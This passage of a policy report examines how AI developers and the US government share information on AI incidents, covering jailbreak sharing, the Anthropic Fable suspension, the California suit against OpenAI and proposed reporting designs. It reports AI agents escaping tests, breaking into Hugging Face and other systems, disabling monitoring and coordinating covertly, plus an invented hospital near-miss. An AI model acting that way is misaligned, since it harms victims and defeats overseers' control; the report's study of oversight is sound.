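The Forum has said publicly that the agreement protects intellectual property and complies with competition law, but not how. The agreement's narrow scope helps with both, because a company can warn its rivals about a jailbreak without revealing how it trained the model or discussing prices. Information about capabilities of concern is harder to share, because a company that describes what its unreleased model can do also reveals how far ahead it is.

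In June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export control law. He said they also need to know when information they volunteer to the government might become public (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

### What the Forum has disclosed about the results

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared all three kinds of information. Its *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for questions about biology or hacking that people could ask for either harmless or dangerous purposes.

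The update does not give the number of warnings, who sent them, how quickly they arrived or whether any company changed a safeguard because of one. Unlike the details of a jailbreak, a yearly total would not help people use one. Totals can be revealing, as with the inspector general's count of participants in CISA's automatic sharing service.

Counts for each member would also help to test the economists' models of sharing between rivals. Customers cannot see which Forum members contribute, so they cannot reward them as Gal-Or and Ghose's model requires. Gordon and colleagues' model predicts that members would free-ride. The update is evidence that members share something, which is more than that model predicts, but it is equally consistent with one useful warning a year and one a day.

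The members have a strong common interest in stopping *distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publicly raised concerns about it in February 2026. Meserole told Congress that unauthorised distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that guidance on it would be especially valuable. He did not describe what the members had told each other about it.

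A cheap copy of one member's model competes with every member's products, so all members gain from catching the copiers. But the most useful warning would name a suspicious customer, and competitors that jointly refuse to serve a customer risk breaking antitrust law. This may be why the Forum wants guidance on distillation in particular.

Two major American developers are not among the six members. The government's voluntary arrangements include a different group of companies:

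| Company | Forum agreement | Government testing before release (June 2026) | White House accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Not listed | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Not listed | Yes |

The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing information with other frontier developers. In December the accord's signatories agreed to coordinate through the Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). That agreement connects SpaceX and Nvidia to the Forum. Chinese developers take part in none of the three arrangements.

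### Federal channels

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before their release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic joined first, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had followed by June 2026, according to Business Standard. The government learns from these tests what a model can do, but not what the model later does inside the company.

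On 2 June President Trump signed an order that extends this approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) describes a voluntary process. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using secret tests of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer can then choose those partners together.

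An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The final order also states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model. Officials are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company that hands over its model has no right to learn what the testers found.

The same order created the clearinghouse for software flaws, GOLD EAGLE. AI has made such a body more useful, because Anthropic's Mythos model alone found 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software in about two months. If two companies' models find the same flaw in the software that hospital pharmacies use, GOLD EAGLE is meant to check both reports, recognise that they describe one flaw, and open a single case in the system CISA already uses to notify software makers, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes. The hospitals would benefit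 once the maker wrote a fix and they installed it.

The White House's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse is the federal channel most likely to help potential victims, but it covers only software flaws. A hospital would not learn from it that an AI agent had already been inside its network. When the clearinghouse opened, the White House declined to name the companies taking part (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, lists liability and confidentiality among the matters companies should consider before joining.

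A third channel, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, does not seem to exist yet. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for the centre, which would share information about threats to AI security. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when the centre would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No agency appears to have announced its opening since then.

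Some of the delay may come from disagreement about whether a new centre is needed. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's existing centre, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that companies should use the centres they already have. Meserole similarly told Congress that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions.

The White House also left CISA, the agency with the most experience of this work, out of the Super Intelligence Force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that this could hamper the Force's work with critical infrastructure operators. On 12 November the Force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

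### What the government told Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The two products share one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public three days earlier with strong safeguards against hacking. It offered Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both products for everyone.

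The government had acted on a warning from Amazon. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). No law required the companies to contact officials, and the information reached senior officials within two days of Fable's release.

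The government shared much less information in return. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". A source at the company told Axios that officials had called at 1 p.m. that day and given it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

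Accounts from reporters who saw the letter largely support this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing the law, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). A Reuters story carried by Miami Herald (2026) reported that he did mention a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. That reason could apply to almost any very capable model, and a company could not learn from it what to fix.

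Anthropic knew roughly what the dispute was about. In its statement, the company mentioned verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a demonstration it had reviewed, and a report it believed was the basis for the order. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the administration had told Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Both sides describe conversations about a jailbreak and a disagreement over how serious it was. Anthropic's complaint is accurate about the letter, but it would be misleading if it meant that officials had told the company nothing.

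Anthropic may not have heard about another of the government's concerns. The White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. If that was the main reason for the order, Anthropic was responding to the wrong concern. The government lifted the restrictions after the company had dealt with the jailbreak, which suggests that the jailbreak mattered, but officials also obtained broader security promises from Anthropic.

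In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). When Just Security analysed the case, the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The most likely legal basis is a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence.

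A private letter also left other developers without an official account of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that all of them could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. The makers of those models needed the warning too if the government was right to be alarmed. If the finding was minor, as Anthropic held, outside experts could have pointed this out had the government published its reason. Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft strategist, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and thought the response "way out of line" with it.

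### What changed afterwards

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, give them its reports on misuse before publication, and take part in the clearinghouse. These commitments to share go beyond the June order's requests, but Anthropic made them while two of its main products depended on the government's approval.

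Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its June proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two measures. It might score high on the other two, because it mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The proposal does not explain how to combine the scores, which Anthropic and the government would have needed to agree on.

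The episode may also affect what companies choose to report, because a warning about one jailbreak took a product off the market in about a day. Developers now have a reason to keep quiet about similar weaknesses in their own models and a way to hurt a rival by reporting one in its model. Jassy's motives are not known. He also told Bessent that he was worried about every leading developer's models, and Amazon stood to lose from the order because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

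The pressure extended to OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. The company objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most*). Sharing a model with the government is harder to call voluntary when the government has just shut down a competitor's model.

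### The September accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they promised four layers of checks on their most capable models: internal controls to monitor what a model can do and stop it from getting into other people's systems, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to check them independently, and a board committee to oversee all of this.

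Almost all the information stays inside the company. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish the results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contain no promise to tell a regulator, a competitor or a victim about an incident.

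The accord could still make incidents easier to find. OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in without its usual monitoring, and an auditor might have questioned that. The companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

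### Who receives the information?

Some developers voluntarily share information with competitors. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and the Forum's members report exchanging other jailbreaks. But a warning may not change what the recipient does. The industry knew by late July that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, and Anthropic's models still submitted 19 visa applications in August.

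Government receives a good deal of information about models before release, and it heard about the Fable jailbreak almost immediately. It has been less well informed about incidents. It heard about the Hugging Face break-in from the victim, and about the visa applications months after the first one.

Potential victims receive the least information. The Forum shares information only among its members, and the accord does not mention notifying outsiders. The best evidence that companies will warn victims voluntarily is that OpenAI contacted more than 100 organisations, though only after the Hugging Face attack led it to search its old records. Some organisations that AI models broke into never noticed, so they had no reason to ask for information.

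### The industry's case

The Forum argues for voluntary channels partly because they can be selective. Meserole wants them to prioritise information that recipients can act on, which would avoid the overload that European aviation authorities face. He said he was not lobbying for any particular policy, but his advice favours strengthening the present channels over creating new ones.

Companies also see incidents that nobody else can. Anthropic's monitoring detected a cyberattack that people only supervised, and the American think tank CNAS (2026) cites it as a reason for companies and government to share information. The June order supports the worry that companies will keep quiet about such incidents if they fear a penalty. It also shows that making a channel voluntary does not remove this fear, because officials can use what they learn there to act under a different law.

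Voluntary agreements can also start sooner. The Forum's members were exchanging warnings within a year of signing, while the rules under the 2022 cyber reporting act are still unfinished. But the proposed AI sharing centre, which would also be voluntary, has been under discussion for more than 16 months. Only six members, all large AI companies, had to agree to the Forum's arrangement, and they left out the hospitals, websites and public agencies that their models might harm.

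Not every member wants to keep the system voluntary. Anthropic called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. After the June order, it had an obvious interest in rules that would also bind the government.

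## Which safeguards fit AI incidents?

NASA can protect a pilot by deleting her name from a report, because thousands of other pilots might have made the same mistake. Deleting a company's name protects an AI developer far less. If a published report described agents escaping from a hacking test of an unreleased model, only a handful of companies could be responsible, and since July 2026 most readers would guess OpenAI, rightly or wrongly.

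Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise their reports and combine several into one, so that a company that looks hard for problems does not suffer for finding them. A regulator could use the totals to see whether escapes were becoming more common, but totals could not warn anybody about a particular flaw. With so few companies, they would also do little to hide who had reported the incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the other developers reported 20 cases between them (an invented figure), readers could still infer that most of a published total of about 100 came from OpenAI.

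Individual employees have more to gain from anonymity, since a developer may employ thousands of people. But perhaps only ten of them saw the incident, and the company knows who they are. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a federal reporting office where people could disclose their names only to its staff. It also proposes a ban on retaliation, which would protect employees even if their company guessed who had made the report.

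### Details that help attackers and rivals

A pilot's account of drifting off her altitude is no use to a terrorist, but an account of how AI agents broke out of a test may describe a flaw that thousands of organisations still have in their software. It may also reveal to competitors what an unreleased model can do. Arnold and Llerena want reports to explain how the model under test differed from the public ones and when the company plans to restart its tests, which competitors would also want to know.

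Croxton and colleagues propose reassuring companies by requiring as little information as possible, accepting as much as they wish to give, and letting only government agencies see sensitive system details. This suits a voluntary scheme, but in a compulsory one, requiring so little produces the same reports with little detail that the state laws already allow.

Arnold and Llerena propose a better approach to compulsory reports. If a full report would interfere with the repair, the company would first send a minimal notice, then send the rest after the incident was over or when officials asked for it. Officials would also have the power to investigate. This fits what developers know at each stage, since OpenAI was able to disclose its agents' break-in at Hugging Face weeks before it published an account of the earlier warnings.

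### Nobody has to explain the cause

No independent body has the legal power to investigate why an AI incident happened, as the NTSB does for air crashes. The investigators who went into OpenAI after the break-in worked on terms that the company set. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a permanent investigation agency. It would also require developers to design systems that support investigations, perhaps with something like a flight recorder that captures the model's state and surroundings during an incident.

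Developers already record a great deal, as OpenAI's search through billions of old runs shows. A recorder rule would help mainly by specifying what they must keep, for how long, and who may read it. Myrow reports that after the break-in, 15 states had to write to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records.

AI investigators can rerun an incident with one thing changed, which crash investigators cannot do with a flight. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it replayed its July test and told the model that the target was a real person. But this requires access to the model, and the investigators at OpenAI did not have access to the main model involved.

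A lawsuit can partly fill the gap. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that requiring each side to hand over evidence could produce a fuller account of the break-in. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. A court would also decide whether one company broke the law, while other developers may need to know something different, such as which monitoring would have caught the agents. Both sides also have more reason to be guarded than they would in an NTSB investigation.

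### Collecting reports and punishing companies

The White House is now trying something close to the plan the FAA abandoned in 1975, under which pilots would have reported hazards to the agency that could punish them.

PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October 2026, five days after the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately. The FTC wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing.

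The FTC had opened its inquiry that summer, before the Force existed, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas were therefore not a response to any company's report to the Force. But a company deciding whether to report the next incident has to consider where the report might end up.

The Force has since put the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, in charge of law enforcement, while Emil Michael handles reporting, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Law enforcement and reporting belong to two committees of the same body. The White House's account of the Force's first meeting, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes it, mentions no barrier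 between the committees. Clayton also wants dialogue with the companies to be "candid and comprehensive", MeriTalk reported.

In November, Trump's AI task force discussed letting critical infrastructure providers report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Protecting these providers is easy to justify because they are usually the victims. Protecting a developer whose agent did the hacking is harder to justify, although the developer may be the only organisation that knows what happened.

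### The California lawsuit

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing, breaking a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct was a public nuisance. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the Hugging Face break-in "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

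Much of the evidence in California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes from the company itself. OpenAI supplied the figure of more than 80 losses of control, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents had disabled its monitoring, and a research paper in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

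The complaint also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. It says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. The state has used both what OpenAI disclosed and what it allegedly withheld against it, so another developer's lawyer could conclude that either more or less disclosure is safer.

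The fines are unlikely to decide the matter. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The state could count differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement, and reach a much larger sum. It also wants a judge to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more.

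### Does enforcement make companies quieter?

Bonta argues for enforcement on the grounds that developers have a duty to keep their models from attacking people's systems, during testing as well as after release. A company held responsible only for failing to report incidents would have little reason to prevent them. Chris Parker, a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, compares AI incidents to product recalls, in which a company often knows of a defect that regulators and customers cannot see. He argues in Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that such systems need rewards for disclosure and credible consequences for failing to act. The comparison has limits, because a carmaker can replace a faulty part, while a model may behave differently when its instructions or surroundings change.

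Parker's colleague Timothy Laseter worries more about punishment. He says the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses because they expected a report to bring penalties or an unwarranted shutdown. The June order against Anthropic's models gave them reason to expect such a shutdown.

Enforcement could do more damage by discouraging companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched its old records, and California could add each new case it finds that way to its complaint. A developer that never searches has nothing to report and avoids enforcement unless a victim notices.

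The evidence is mixed on whether fear of enforcement discourages disclosure. Anthropic published its own incidents on 9 October, about a week after the FTC said it was investigating, so the inquiry did not stop it from disclosing them. But Anthropic had already told the State Department about the visa applications and may have expected the story to come out. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that Anthropic warned, in the filing for its stock market listing, that officials might single it out for investigation or enforcement. The warning concerned its public statements on AI policy, not its incident reports. Still, a company that expects selective enforcement has less reason to trust an official who promises leniency.

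Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary disclosure brings more scrutiny to the companies that cooperate than to those that don't. Mandatory reporting would reduce that disadvantage, since every developer would have to report the same kinds of incident.

The NASA scheme suggests a compromise, because it limits the use of the report but leaves the FAA free to act on other evidence. A similar rule for AI would have let California sue over the Hugging Face attack, since Hugging Face had its own records, but would have barred the state from using the list of 80 cases that OpenAI supplied. California would have lost its best evidence of a pattern. In return, it might hear about incidents at other developers that it would otherwise miss, though nobody can say how many.

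The aviation rule would need changes, though, because it covers only inadvertent mistakes. OpenAI deliberately ran its tests without the usual monitoring, so copying the rule word for word might protect very little of what developers need to report. Protecting deliberate risks completely would be worse, because a company could take any risk and be protected by reporting it afterwards.

### Three designs for a better system

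The main proposals differ most in what companies would have to report. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, set out its plan in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

| | Arnold and Llerena | Future Society | Croxton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Compulsory | Compulsory for the gravest events, otherwise voluntary | Voluntary |
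| What to report | Surprising or dangerous capabilities, safety failures, model theft and loss of control, even without harm | Compulsory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Voluntary for near misses | Actual and plausible harms of any kind |
| Recipient | Agencies with powers to investigate | A federal database | A federal office, probably at NIST |
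| Who else learns | Federal and allied governments, vulnerable companies and, where suitable, the public | Other companies | Contributors, and the public in less detail |

The Future Society's list would probably have left the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents to voluntary reporting, because neither killed anyone or disrupted critical infrastructure. Arnold and Llerena's trigger would cover both, but it requires a company to judge, by a deadline, whether an event would change the government's understanding of the risks. Arnold and Llerena therefore want an agency to write detailed rules and to drop categories of event once everybody understands them.

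Dixon and Frase would also combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, and let the public report incidents. Voluntary reporting alone missed many incidents in healthcare, while a fixed list of events that must be reported will miss new kinds. Their research is also evidence against leaving reporting to the states. American states adopted a common list of serious medical errors in different ways, so nobody could combine their figures nationally. The three AI laws share a definition, which should help, but reports under them go to three different sets of recipients.

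Croxton and colleagues chose NIST to host their proposed office because, like NASA in aviation, it does not punish the companies it works with. That reason looked more convincing in 2024. In June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department, which NIST belongs to, led Anthropic to shut off two products. The office could also share reports with the Justice Department and the FTC, though it should try to limit retribution against companies that report voluntarily. NASA can promise pilots more protection because it keeps no copy of their names.

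The plan has a good answer to free-riding. Contributors would get faster and fuller access to other people's reports, and a company would lose that access if it refused to let others see even a redacted version of its own. A developer might still gain access by submitting trivial reports, and a hospital with nothing to report would see only the public version. Croxton and colleagues estimate the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year.

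### Lawsuits and useless reports

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping reporting duties would burden companies, produce information of little use and expose them to lawsuits. He prefers a narrow focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that reporting lowers the risk of losing a lawsuit, because a company that learned from others' incidents and improved its systems can show that it acted reasonably.

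The California case supports Thierer's position on litigation. OpenAI had published detailed reports and was still sued, partly on the basis of those reports. Jeanmarie's argument might still help OpenAI at trial, but it would not have prevented the lawsuit.

Thierer's objection about useless reports is less convincing, at least where the duty covers only frontier developers. If eight developers each filed 80 reports a year (invented figures), an office would receive about 12 a week, which a small staff could read. CISA, by contrast, expected its cyber rule to cover 316,000 organisations. His objection would be much stronger against a law that also covered every business using AI.

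### A near miss under two designs

This near miss and the two designs are invented. During a test of an unreleased model, a developer's agents find an unknown flaw in a file-sharing program, use it to reach the internet and try some stolen passwords on a hospital's login page, none of which work. Staff discover this on day 0. The law requires a short notice within three days and a full report within 15, and forbids the state from using either against the developer. The company files the notice on day 2 and the report on day 14, and its lawyers advise it to tell nobody else. A second developer uses the same program and plans a similar test for day 40.

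One design keeps the report with the state office that receives it, while the other gives that office 24 hours to pass each part to whoever can act on it.

| By | The report stays with the office | The office must pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | Only the developer and the office know about the flaw and the passwords | The program's maker knows about the flaw. The hospital knows that an agent tried its login page, and with which passwords |
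| Day 15 | The office also knows that the agents left instructions for one another on an internal server | The maker has released a fix, and the hospital has changed its passwords. Other developers have a summary, without the company's name, of how the agents cooperated |
| Day 60 | The second developer's agents have escaped through the same flaw and broken into a clinic, which detected them itself. The office has two reports about one flaw | The second developer installed the fix and began monitoring its internal servers before its test. The first has heard from the office what became of its report |

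If the report is passed on, the other developers can probably guess whose agents these were, and they learn something about what an unreleased model can do. More people also learn of the flaw before a fix exists. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking it, telling ten organisations on day 3 would carry almost a 10% risk of a leak, compared with 1% for telling only the maker. The hospital needs the information about the passwords but not about the flaw, and the other developers can wait until there is a fix.

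Developers might also report fewer near misses if they knew that their reports would be shared. Even if they reported only half as many, the second design would do better in cases like this, because the report that stayed in the office protected nobody outside it.

The result also depends on someone reading the warnings. If the office had written to a mailbox that the hospital checked once a fortnight, the passwords might still have been in use on day 15. The office would need to keep calling until somebody at the hospital confirmed they had read the message.
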